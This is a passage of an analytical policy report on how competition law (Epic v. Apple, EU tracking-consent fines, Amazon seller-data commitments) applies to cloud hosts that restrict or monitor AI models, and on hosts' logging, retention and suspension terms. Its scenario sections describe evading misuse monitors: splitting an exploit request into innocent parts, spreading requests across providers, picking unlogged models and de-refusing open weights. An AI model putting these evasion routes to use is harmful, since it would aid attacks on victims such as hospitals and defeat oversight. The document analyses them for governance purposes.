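Apple lost on its third rule, which forbade developers to mention other ways of paying. Gonzalez Rogers held in 2021 that the rule broke California's unfair competition law, and she ordered Apple to stop enforcing it. Her injunction took effect in January 2024, after appeals failed. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Apple responded by charging 27% on purchases made through outside links, heavily restricting how developers could present the links, and showing users a "scare screen" before they left the app. A developer who used a link saved three percentage points in commission, about what it costs to process a card payment.

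In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025) reports that she found Apple had wilfully broken the injunction and a senior executive had testified falsely, and that she referred the matter to federal prosecutors. 9to5Mac quotes her as writing that Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, had argued for complying, but that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had sided with the finance team. Her order also cites a message from an employee drafting the warning, who favoured the words "external website" because they sounded scary.

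The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December, in an opinion reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). But it disagreed with Gonzalez Rogers's ban on all commissions on linked purchases and told her to work out what Apple could fairly charge, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports. The law firm Perkins Coie reads the ruling as limiting the fee to the costs Apple needs to incur for the links, plus some payment for its intellectual property.

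The dispute is now before the U.S. Supreme Court, which agreed on June 30 to decide only whether a court can punish a company for violating an injunction's "spirit" (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, and companies including Spotify and Microsoft urged the justices in late November to uphold the contempt ruling.

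The same judge thus found that Apple was sincere about security in one rule and acted in bad faith in another. A host's record of good safety work is therefore a poor guide to why it imposed a particular restriction. A warning before an outside payment page also seems sensible to an observer, since some of those pages are fraudulent. The evidence of Apple's motive was in internal messages, which the judge obtained because she was enforcing an injunction. A lab that suspected its host of exaggerating a danger would seldom have access to similar evidence.

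### The French fine over tracking consent

Since April 2021, Apple has required app makers to ask users' permission, through a pop-up Apple designed, before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. On March 31, 2025, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million over this policy, called App Tracking Transparency. The authority's *Targeted advertising* accepts that protecting users' privacy was a legitimate aim and that Apple could go further than the law required, but concludes that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate.

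Permission obtained through Apple's pop-up did not satisfy French data-protection law, so publishers also had to show their own consent request. Users therefore had to agree twice, although a single refusal was enough. Apple at first asked for no consent in its own apps, and later introduced only a single pop-up. Small publishers suffered most because they depended on data from other companies' apps, while Meta and Google had plenty of their own.

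France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, advised the competition authority that "a marginal improvement" to Apple's pop-up would keep the protection while removing the duplication. Apple's defenders could argue that a privacy tool is meant to make tracking harder, and that the advertising associations that complained had money at stake. The CNIL's answer was more persuasive than the associations' because the regulator had no such interest. It also had the right expertise, and it identified a less restrictive alternative, which Epic had failed to prove in its own case.

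The merits of Apple's appeal in the French case were still undecided in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion to the French authority and fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, after working with Italy's data protection authority. It found that Apple could have given users the same protection with a single request for consent. By March 2026, competition authorities in Poland, Portugal and Brazil had also opened proceedings, according to ZAW (2026), a German advertising federation with an interest in the outcome.

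Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, put more emphasis on unequal treatment. Its preliminary view was that Apple's rules might amount to self-preferencing because they were stricter for others than for Apple. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the authority closed the case in August 2026 without a fine, in return for seven-year commitments supervised by a trustee. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the pop-up, let publishers use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and give them three ways to avoid asking twice.

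These changes make the pop-up for other companies' apps milder. That may be fair to publishers, and the old wording may have been slanted, but people who read the new version may also agree to more tracking. A platform can achieve equal treatment either by becoming stricter with itself or by becoming more lenient with everyone else. The choice would matter a great deal with a dangerous model, because a regulator could end a cloud firm's double standard by making it restore the lab's model, even if restricting the firm's own model would be safer.

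### Strictly necessary and proportionate

The EU's Digital Markets Act includes a version of this reasoning. Under Article 6(4), a company whose operating system falls under the Act must let users install other companies' apps and app stores. It may still act against software that would endanger the integrity of the device or the operating system, but its measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it must justify them. An explanatory recital at the start of the Act adds that the company must show that no less restrictive means would protect that integrity. The Act treats security settings for users similarly.

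Article 6(7) has a matching exception to the duty to let other companies' products work with a phone's hardware and software. The Italian Competition Authority began investigating Apple's compliance with that duty in 2026, after concerns about access for rival consumer cloud services.

The American and European tests can lead to different results on the same facts, because they place the burden differently.

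| Test | Who has to deal with the less restrictive alternative |
|---|---|
| American rule of reason, as in *Epic v. Apple* | The complaining company must prove that one exists, works virtually as well and costs little more |
| European law on abuse of dominance, as in the tracking cases | The authority must prove an abuse; it can find a milder option with a specialist regulator's help, and the company must support any justification it offers |
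| Digital Markets Act | The platform must show that its measure is strictly necessary and that nothing milder would do |

Apple's conduct in Europe suggests that the burden of proof matters. Since March 2024 Apple has allowed other app stores on iPhones in the EU. It checks every app for basic safety, using automated checks and human reviewers, before the developer can distribute it outside Apple's App Store. Apple also introduced new fees for the use of its technology. This is close to the arrangement that the American judges considered safe enough but that Epic could not describe in sufficient detail. Apple says this arrangement exposes users to more risk, and it may be right. But once the law gives a platform's operator a reason to design a workable alternative, the operator can do so much more easily than an outsider can.

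The Act's integrity exceptions cover operating systems, phones and virtual assistants, but not a cloud firm's catalogue of models. The Act can apply to cloud services, and the EU's pending inquiries may bring Amazon's and Microsoft's under it. Slaughter and May's *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that a wider review of the Act could also lead to stricter requirements for AI and the cloud. If legislators copied the existing exceptions into rules for hosts, they would protect the host's own systems rather than outsiders. A model that helps a customer write malware, for example, does no damage to the servers it runs on. A safety exception for hosts would therefore have to mention harm to outsiders explicitly.

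### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon sells goods on its website and lets independent sellers do the same. In November 2020 the European Commission told the company that it had probably broken EU competition law. After analysing a sample of more than 80 million transactions, officials took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using sellers' private figures, such as orders, revenue and visits to their offers, to decide what to sell and at what price. Amazon could therefore see how a new product sold for someone else before taking the risk that retailers ordinarily take when they stock one.

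Amazon disagreed, and the Commission closed the case in December 2022 with binding commitments, without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated systems would use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, including for its own brands. It also agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing which offer to feature on a product's page, and to show a second offer if it differed enough in price or delivery. The data promise lasts five years, and a trustee monitors it. The Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach without first proving that Amazon violated competition law.

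The supervision matters because Amazon already had its own rule. *Amazon Scooped Up Data From Its Own Sellers to Launch Competing Products* (Mattioli, 2020), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that employees had looked at individual sellers' figures while developing Amazon's own brands. Amazon said its policy forbade this and opened an internal investigation. A cloud firm that offers only a similar policy on its customers' prompts gives weaker protection than the supervised commitment Amazon gave the Commission.

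The Digital Markets Act has since made the rule permanent for the platforms it covers. Article 6(2) forbids them to compete with their business users by using non-public data that those users generate on the platform. If the EU brings a cloud service under the Act, this provision would help labs most directly, because the FTC's staff found that cloud firms could learn a lot about their partners.

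### What economists measured

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied which sellers Amazon chooses to compete with. Of more than 160,000 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon's American site, Amazon had begun selling about 3% ten months later. It was more likely to pick popular, well-reviewed products and less likely to pick ones that took a lot of work to sell. The products it picked then had higher demand and lower shipping costs than similar products it left alone, so customers benefited. But the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on the site.

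This doesn't prove that Amazon used private data, because anyone can see which products have good reviews and high sales ranks. A 3% rate over ten months is also modest. The finding about discouraged sellers is more relevant to labs. A lab that expects its host to copy whatever works may withhold information from it, including the results of safety tests that would reveal what its next model can do.

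In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and where each product appeared in the results. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers got by paying for a sponsored listing.

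The gap could partly reflect qualities that the extension could not record, such as fewer returns. It is still good evidence of a systematic difference, and the economists obtained it without Amazon's cooperation or internal documents. Outsiders could study a host's safety filters similarly, by sending identical harmless requests to the host's own model and to a lab's and comparing how often the filters block requests to each. This would show whether the host treats the two models unequally, but it would not show the reason.

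### Applying the tests to a removed model

Suppose a cloud firm withdraws a lab's newest model from its managed model service, saying that customers have bypassed the model's safeguards and are using it to write working malware. The firm also sells a model of similar ability. The platform cases offer four ways to examine the firm's decision.

The most obvious question is whether the firm applies the same rule to itself. The incentive model already gave a reason to check whether a ban covers the host's own product, but the tracking cases show that a rule can cover everyone and still treat rivals worse. Apple eventually asked for consent in its own apps, but only once, while users of competitors' apps had to agree twice. A host could likewise have one written policy for all models, but require outside testing of the lab's model and accept its own engineers' assurances about its own. It should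 therefore try the same attack on both models and let an independent tester see the results.

Whether removing a model is necessary depends on how much danger the removal prevents. If customers can buy the same model from two other clouds and from the lab itself, most people who want to misuse it will switch to another seller, and the removal will prevent little harm. A host can answer that it is responsible only for what happens on its own machines. That is a reasonable argument for banning a particular criminal, but a weaker one for taking the model away from thousands of harmless customers.

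The host would also have to explain why nothing milder would work. It could suspend the offending accounts, block the dangerous type of request, restrict the model to customers whose identity it has checked, or let the lab run the service, as Anthropic does on the Claude Platform. Suspending accounts makes sense when a few people are responsible, but it doesn't help much if anyone can copy the method from an online forum. A temporary withdrawal may then be the only measure that works, and the host should say what must be fixed before the model can return.

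The American burden of proof would be badly suited to this dispute. The lab would have to show that a milder measure was virtually as effective, but on a service such as Bedrock the host has the prompts and the lab ordinarily doesn't. The European approach puts the burden on the host, which has the evidence. Its weakness is that a host might delay acting while it waits for its lawyers. A rule could deal with that by letting the host withdraw a model at once and requiring it to justify the decision to a neutral body within a few weeks. That body would need the kind of technical knowledge that the CNIL brought to the French case. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, could plausibly advise it.

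Separating data is harder for a cloud host than for an online marketplace. Amazon's retail staff do not need to see a seller's private figures, but someone at a cloud firm must be able to read suspicious prompts to investigate them. Those prompts also reveal what customers use the lab's model for and where it performs badly, which would interest the teams that build and sell the firm's own model. The safety team therefore has to keep this data from those teams, with an exception for methods of attack. If it learns how to defeat the lab's safeguards, it should be free to warn colleagues that the same method may work on their model.

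### Where labs differ from app makers

Only a handful of Apple's millions of registered developers had persuaded it to change its standard contract. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their cloud contracts individually and are among the cloud firms' largest customers. A large lab can insist on advance notice and a right of appeal, so it needs less legal protection than a small app maker, but it can also use that bargaining power to resist a well-founded ban. Small developers who publish a model through a cloud catalogue have a bargaining position much closer to that of Apple's developers.

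Labs can also reach customers in more ways. Even Fortnite had alternatives. After Apple removed it, players moved about 87% of their iPhone spending on the game to other platforms, such as game consoles, and Apple lost its commission on that money. Customers of a withdrawn model often have an even closer substitute, the identical model on another cloud.

The biggest difference is the possible harm. A malicious app mainly hurts people who install it, and Apple can delete it, but a model that helped someone cause an epidemic would hurt people who had never heard of it, and withdrawing the model would not undo the damage. These cases moved too slowly for such an emergency. More than four years passed between the first French complaint about tracking consent and the fine, and *Epic v. Apple* has lasted over six. A host facing such a danger should not need the proof that a court would demand for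 a payment rule. But claims about rare catastrophes are also the hardest to check, which makes them an attractive pretext for restricting a rival. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest for short suspensions that an independent tester reviews.

All of these disputes were about platforms that restricted other companies too much. The tests are of limited use when a host restricts a lab too little, which it may do if it shares in the lab's revenue. For example, a cloud firm that ignored misuse of both the lab's model and its own would still be treating everyone equally.

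## Hosting terms: what cloud firms may see, forbid and cut off

How much misuse a cloud host can find depends partly on what its customers let it read. Amazon, Google and Microsoft set this out in published terms, which they revised often in 2026. AWS alone changed its rules on abuse detection several times between June and September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. The main reason was Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic would not sell without a month's record of how most customers used it.

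### Whose rules bind the customer

A bank that buys Claude through Bedrock must follow both Anthropic's rules and AWS's. AWS sends the bill, but Anthropic is the seller, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The bank therefore agrees to the Bedrock version of Anthropic's commercial terms, dated August 18, 2025. These include Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries, and require the bank to answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses Claude. The bank must also follow AWS's acceptable use policy, which covers its services generally, and the Responsible AI Policy that AWS (2026) applied to its AI services in its terms of May 11.

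AWS itself sells the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Users of these models deal with AWS and accept the licence Alibaba published with the weights, but they sign no sales contract with Alibaba.

AWS tells public-sector customers that limits on using AI models for policing, surveillance and facial recognition vary by model. Some limits are absolute, and for others a customer such as a police force has to ask the model's maker, rather than AWS, for an exception.

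Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models under its own Azure terms, so customers must follow Microsoft's code of conduct, but it classes Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product". Google offers Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms, which Google Cloud enforces with its own monitoring.

The choice of seller can decide whether a lab's regional limits apply. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking direct access from mainland China, while Microsoft said its own OpenAI service for customers there had not changed. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's regional policy also binds Bedrock customers, but AWS holds the account records, and a Singapore company with a Chinese parent may look like any other Singapore company. Anthropic can ask such a customer for proof only if it has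 a reason to be suspicious.

### Rented machines

A customer who installs a downloaded model on a rented machine has fewer rules to follow. AWS's Responsible AI Policy applies to the AI services and models that AWS provides, so it doesn't cover this setup, but the company's general acceptable use policy does. Google Cloud has a similar general policy, which forbids illegal activity and violating other people's rights. These rules cover breaking into a hospital's network, which is illegal with or without AI. They are less useful for work that is legal but alarming, such as training a model to find security holes in widely used software.

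The larger obstacle is that AWS's terms bar its staff from accessing customers' content on the Nitro system, the design behind its modern servers, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. AWS can require a customer to provide information showing that it is complying with the rules, but AWS needs a reason to ask, such as a complaint from a victim, a burst of strange network traffic or a stolen credit card.

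Amazon monitors one product that lies between a managed model and a bare machine. Customers can adapt its Nova models and run them on SageMaker, an AWS service for deploying a customer's own models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic checks of inputs and outputs, with no human review. So a host can monitor a model that a customer has altered if the host supplies the software that serves it. A customer can avoid the checks by installing a different model on a bare machine.

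### What the hosts store and read

Abuse monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each request for signs of forbidden use. A classifier that sees one request at a time can miss an attack split into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, gives this as the reason for storing data. The lab argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so a monitor has to be able to compare new requests with earlier ones.

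How much customer traffic Amazon keeps depends on the model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on October 17, 2026, AWS keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. For OpenAI's models, except the downloadable ones, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and describes only automated analysis of it. Neither rule mentions Amazon's own Nova models. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, AWS's *Data retention* (October 23) says that Bedrock keeps nothing, whichever setting the customer chooses.

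Google generally logs less of what customers do with its own models than with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. For most Gemini models, Google may store prompts that look suspicious for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which is separate from the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. For Claude Fable and OpenAI's main GPT models, Google stores every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the lab has approved an exemption. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on July 30, 2026, overrides customers' earlier choices about their data, and they must normally accept it before using these models. An earlier version, from May, allowed storage for up to 60 days.

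A company with a master agreement can thus use most Gemini models without abuse logs, but by default Google records everything the company asks Claude Fable. This is the pattern expected from the example of the million-dollar customer, in which a host is most lenient with customers of its own model. It also gives Gemini a commercial advantage, because many companies dislike being logged. However, the strict treatment of Claude comes from Anthropic, which demands it on every cloud. The difference would also be reasonable if ordinary Gemini models were much less useful to an attacker, which an independent tester could check.

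Google logs one special version of its own model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), for all customers. It stores these logs in the customer's own environment, and its staff have no right to read them if the customer has a master agreement. But it stores logs of the other labs' models outside the customer's account, and its staff may read those when necessary.

Microsoft's systems and staff analyse prompts and responses for harmful content and patterns of misuse, according to Microsoft's data documentation from May 2026. This applies to the models Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's. Anthropic's own rules apply to Claude on Foundry. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models Anthropic considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. For these models, Anthropic requires at least 30 days of storage and automated review by default on all three clouds.

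| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the terms | May to October 2026 | July to November 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026; Anthropic's rules, November 2026 |
| Storage: host's own models | Nova not on the storage list | Suspicious Gemini prompts, up to 90 days | Microsoft may store prompts |
| Storage: OpenAI's main models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days | Microsoft may store prompts |
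| Storage: Claude Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, at least 30 days |
| Human review by the host | Flagged Claude Fable traffic | Flagged prompts | Models Microsoft sells directly |
| Who approves exemptions | Anthropic for Claude; AWS with the lab for others | The lab, for its own models; automatic for most Gemini use under a master agreement | Microsoft for models it sells directly; Anthropic for Claude |
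| Grounds for suspension | Breaking the rules or not replying | Not fixing the problem, or repeated or severe abuse | Same as Google |

### Whether the lab finds out

On Google Cloud, a customer who wants to use Claude Fable 5 must agree to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. In November, Google said that both Google and the labs run automated tools on the stored data. The Google Cloud documentation from August had mentioned only Google's tools.

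Amazon adopted a similar arrangement and then dropped it. On June 9, 2026, it added a clause that required users of certain Anthropic models to let AWS transfer their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. By September 1 it had deleted the clause, as ConductAtlas's comparison of the two versions shows, but it kept its own right to review suspicious prompts. In August, while the clause was still in force, AWS promised customers in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* that their inputs and outputs were "never shared with model providers". AWS now says it does not share content with labs. Customers who still have the old sharing setting on can keep using Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but the setting now only lets AWS store their content for up to 30 days and review it.

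Anthropic still gets some information from Bedrock. AWS's May terms allow AWS to tell a lab about a customer's use of the lab's model, as long as it leaves out the content. Since June 16, AWS can also pass on labels attached to requests from products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to ConductAtlas. This is meant to let Anthropic measure how people use its products. Such data might show a sudden jump in an account's activity, but not that the user is writing malware.

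Suppose each company investigates a customer after ten suspicious requests in a month. An attacker sends Claude eight such requests directly through Anthropic, eight through Google and eight through Bedrock. Because Google shares its records, Anthropic can count 16 and investigate, provided it works out that the same person is behind both accounts. If Google stopped sharing, each company would count only eight and none would investigate. Anthropic is the natural company to combine these records because its rules apply on every route, but it can't read the prompts that go through Bedrock.

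Amazon's change pleased customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data inside AWS. It also kept a company that both supplies Amazon and competes with it from seeing what Amazon's customers do, so either motive would have led to the same clause.

AWS's terms are less clear about protecting the labs from Amazon. Under Section 1.19, AWS will not use a customer's content or identifiable usage data to compete with that customer. This protects a bank that sends prompts to a lab's model, but the section doesn't mention the lab. AWS does limit its use of stored prompts to detecting violations, and it promises not to train base models on customers' inputs. It may still use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, which could benefit Amazon's Nova models.

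### Why customers don't want to be watched

Many customers have good reasons to refuse monitoring. A law firm's prompts may include privileged documents, a drug company's may describe patients' side effects, and a bank's may reveal an unannounced merger. Rules in these industries often restrict who may see such information. Anthropic's customers told it that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. A store of everything a company has asked an AI model is also an attractive target for thieves. Customers have another reason to keep the host's employees from seeing their data when the host sells competing products.

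The hosts and labs therefore grant exemptions. Microsoft lets approved customers modify abuse monitoring so that its staff do not review their prompts, but it conceded in July 2025 that this may make detection less accurate. By April 2026, Microsoft warned that some advanced models could have stricter approval criteria. Customers using OpenAI's models on Google Cloud apply through Google, but OpenAI decides. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, from late November 2026, says that after approval Google writes no prompts or responses to disk and keeps only operational data, such as the amount of text processed and service speed.

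Exemptions mostly go to big, identifiable companies, which are less likely than an anonymous new account to be run by criminals. But Anthropic says some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen corporate credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring. Google's automatic exemption for Gemini depends on the customer's type of contract, which is an especially rough guide to risk.

Anthropic tried to require data retention for Mythos and Fable 5.1 but met resistance. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that customers had found the rule hard to reconcile with sensitive work. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a comparable policy a month before Anthropic changed its own. Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys.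 Anthropic's software scans the records for attempted cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen logins. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026, and eligible customers could use the models without data retention while they waited.

This works well when the customer is the victim of a thief or a rogue employee. A bank's security team knows its own staff and can stop them faster than a cloud firm could. But if the customer's management is responsible, the warning goes to the wrong people. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and it can withdraw the arrangement. It also says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic. A small company that didn't qualify for an exemption would have less privacy than a large bank,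 though it may handle equally sensitive data.

### Who can ban whom

A host can close a customer's whole cloud account, which cuts off every model and machine the customer uses there, but it can't close an account the customer holds with a lab. A lab can only withdraw its own models and can't close the customer's cloud account.

Anthropic's terms let it suspend a Bedrock customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its usage policy or regional rules. Since AWS runs the service, Anthropic needs AWS to carry out the suspension. In June 2026, Anthropic also asked AWS to remove Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US export-control order, InfoQ (2026) reported. Under the same terms, Anthropic may suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts off something it needs to serve them. A host that suspended Anthropic could therefore interrupt service to people who had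 never dealt with that host.

The hosts promise different amounts of notice. Under its service terms, AWS will notify a customer of prohibited content and allow two business days to remove it before acting. But AWS may act without warning against illegal content or anything that threatens its services, and its separate customer agreement allows immediate suspension when an account endangers other people's security. Google's general cloud terms have long given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy, except in emergencies.

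The process for misuse of AI models is looser. AWS emails the account's registered address to ask what the customer is doing, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply. Google and Microsoft may suspend a customer who fails to fix the problem or whose abuse is severe. These rules give honest customers a chance to explain, since security researchers often make the same requests as criminals, but they also alert real attackers. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to notify a customer of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

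### Who pays when something goes wrong

Anthropic's terms for Bedrock limit each side's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, apart from certain promises to defend the other against lawsuits. Under one of those promises, if a customer breaks the usage policy and a victim sues Anthropic, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the damages. This gives Anthropic some protection when the customer is a bank that can pay, but almost none when the customer is a criminal using a stolen credit card.

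The companies are more generous about copyright. In its May terms, AWS promised to defend customers against claims that the output of its Nova models infringed intellectual property, with no cap on the cost. The covered products did not include Claude or OpenAI's models as such. Anthropic makes its own promise for Claude. These promises help sell the product because business customers worry about being sued over copyright.

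A hospital that lost its records in an attack would get nothing from these contracts, because it signed none of them, and their liability caps would not bind it. It could sue the host for negligence, but it would have to convince a court that the host owed it a duty of care and that a careful host would have prevented the attack. The risk of such a lawsuit gives a host some reason to be careful, but also a reason to avoid broad promises, such as a promise to monitor every customer, because a plaintiff could use a broken promise as evidence.

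### The same cyberattack by six routes

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's network through a flaw in its remote-access software. He asks a model to write a program that exploits the flaw and, if it refuses, splits the job into parts that look like ordinary security testing. What happens next depends on where he bought access to the model.

If a customer uses Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic has the prompts and can compare them with the customer's earlier requests. It can suspend the customer without asking anyone, and it doesn't have to tell the cloud firms that rent it chips.

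When a customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy on Bedrock, AWS holds the evidence. A classifier may flag the conversation, after which an AWS employee may read it, email the customer and close the account. Anthropic may never learn of the violation. AWS's terms allow it to tell Anthropic that it has suspended an account, without revealing the prompts, but do not commit it to doing so. After losing the AWS account, the customer could open one with Anthropic, which might treat them as a new customer.

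Google Cloud offers the best chance of detecting misuse, at least in theory, because Google and Anthropic can both examine the records, though each can assume that the other is watching. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic's storage and review rules apply to Claude, while Microsoft controls the Azure account. If a customer chooses an OpenAI model on Foundry instead, Microsoft monitors use under its own code of conduct and has not publicly promised to tell OpenAI about that customer.

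The attacker's last route is to run an open-weight model on a rented machine. He can remove the model's tendency to refuse, and no company reads his prompts. The host may notice if he launches the attack from the same machine, because scanning a stranger's network produces unusual traffic. If he only writes the program there and launches it from elsewhere, the host may see only a customer paying for a few chips.

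| Route | Who can notice | Who can act | Who need never be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's chip suppliers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, or Anthropic if it finds out | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Other hosts |
| Claude Fable 5 on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic and Microsoft | Other hosts |
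| OpenAI model on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Probably nobody before the attack | The host, after a complaint | The model's maker |

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of host. If an attacker uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS keeps no record of the conversation, so a safeguard has to catch him when he makes the request. After the attack, investigators could not read what Claude had told him. Anthropic accepts this risk because Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable 5, but a patient attacker might prefer a weaker model if no record is kept.

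Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a separate scheme for professionals who test security with their clients' permission. On Google Cloud, verified users of recent Opus and Sonnet models accept full logging for this work, but the addendum does not cover other uses of those models. They give up some privacy in return for help that Claude would refuse to unverified users. This seems a sensible exchange, since the same answer could help a defender or an attacker, and the logs let a reviewer check which one received it.

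### What the hosts may do and what they must do

The three firms' terms use the word "may" in nearly every sentence about enforcement. AWS may review a flagged prompt and may suspend the customer. Google's employees may assess what the classifiers find and may contact the customer. The firmest promises concern storage, such as AWS's statement that it "will" retain all Claude Fable traffic. A host could therefore store a complete record of an attack for 30 days and delete it unread without breaking any promise to its customers.

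Companies have ordinary reasons to write terms this way. A host can't investigate every alarm, and most alarms are false. If it promised customers to suspend every violator, it could face claims over violators it missed and customers it suspended by mistake. But the wording lets the host follow its own incentives when deciding whom to suspend.

Under US federal law, a company that learns of child sexual abuse images on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it doesn't have to search for them. AWS does search for them on Bedrock and may block requests that contain them. No comparable federal law requires a host to report a customer who asks an AI model for help with a cyberattack, and proposals for identity checks would impose a different kind of duty.

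Anthropic has made human review a contractual duty for AWS. AWS says that some labs require this review as a condition of access to their models, and names Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as the models for which this applies. If AWS neglected the work, Anthropic could presumably withhold its next model. This is one of the few safety obligations between a lab and a host that the companies have made public, and, unexpectedly, the lab makes the cloud firm monitor customers. The obligation depends on Anthropic's willingness to enforce it against a company that brings it a large share of its revenue. AWS has not published how many flagged conversations its staff must read, how quickly they must read them, or what they must do next.

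### Models the hosts have not tested

A host could also refuse to list models it hasn't tested. Microsoft says it has used its Responsible AI standards to evaluate the models it sells directly. It has not evaluated Anthropic's models, which include some of the most capable in its Foundry catalogue, or open models from Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. Microsoft advises customers to run their own risk and safety tests on every model in the catalogue.

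Anthropic tests its Claude models before release, and a second set of tests by Microsoft might add little if it only repeated them. But Microsoft invests in Anthropic and earns money from its sales, so the lack of an independent check matters more than it would if the host had no financial interest in Claude. Customers also use the model inside the host's software, with filters they can often adjust, and a lab's tests of its own service may not show how the model behaves there.

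The three firms' frontier safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be too dangerous to release, do little to fill the gap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to assess the risks of their own frontier models and publish their methods. Amazon's February 2025 framework covers frontier models that Amazon develops. The framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, centers on tests of Google's models. California's SB 53 likewise distinguishes developers from resellers.

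Under this arrangement, Amazon could decide that a future Nova model was too good at hacking to release, yet sell a stronger model from OpenAI or Anthropic the same day without breaking its framework. It could point out that the other lab had its own framework and had judged its safeguards sufficient. A host that wanted to be a safety gatekeeper for releases could promise to list models above its own danger thresholds only after seeing evidence that the safeguards worked on its platform. The joint Deployment Safety Board came close to this for OpenAI's models, but Microsoft's statement about Claude suggests that Microsoft did not extend the practice to Anthropic, its newer partner.

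## Tests of the same model sold through different hosts

A lab's tests may not show how its model behaves with a host's chips, software, settings and filters, and the lab may be unable to check. Microsoft, for example, says it runs Azure OpenAI Service entirely on its own servers, "with no runtime connections to the model providers". To find out whether a host delivers what the lab tested, someone has to send the same prompts to both and compare the answers.

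### Eleven of 31 Llama services

The most direct comparison dates from the summer of 2024 and covers only two of the three cloud firms. For *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) bought access to four of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves as a reference.

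A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even two identical copies rarely give the same answer. The test therefore compares whole collections of answers:

1. The researchers took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and had the reference and the host's version each continue every passage ten times.
2. They paired up texts that continued the same passage and counted the positions at which both had the same character. This gave three averages: one for pairs from the reference, one for pairs from the host, and one for mixed pairs.
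3. They added the first two averages and subtracted twice the third.
4. They repeated the calculation many times with both collections drawn from the reference, to learn how large a gap chance alone produces.

Suppose two reference texts match at 12% of positions on average, two of the host's texts at 20%, and a reference text and a host text at 12%. The gap is 12 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 8 points. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 12% and the gap would be close to zero.

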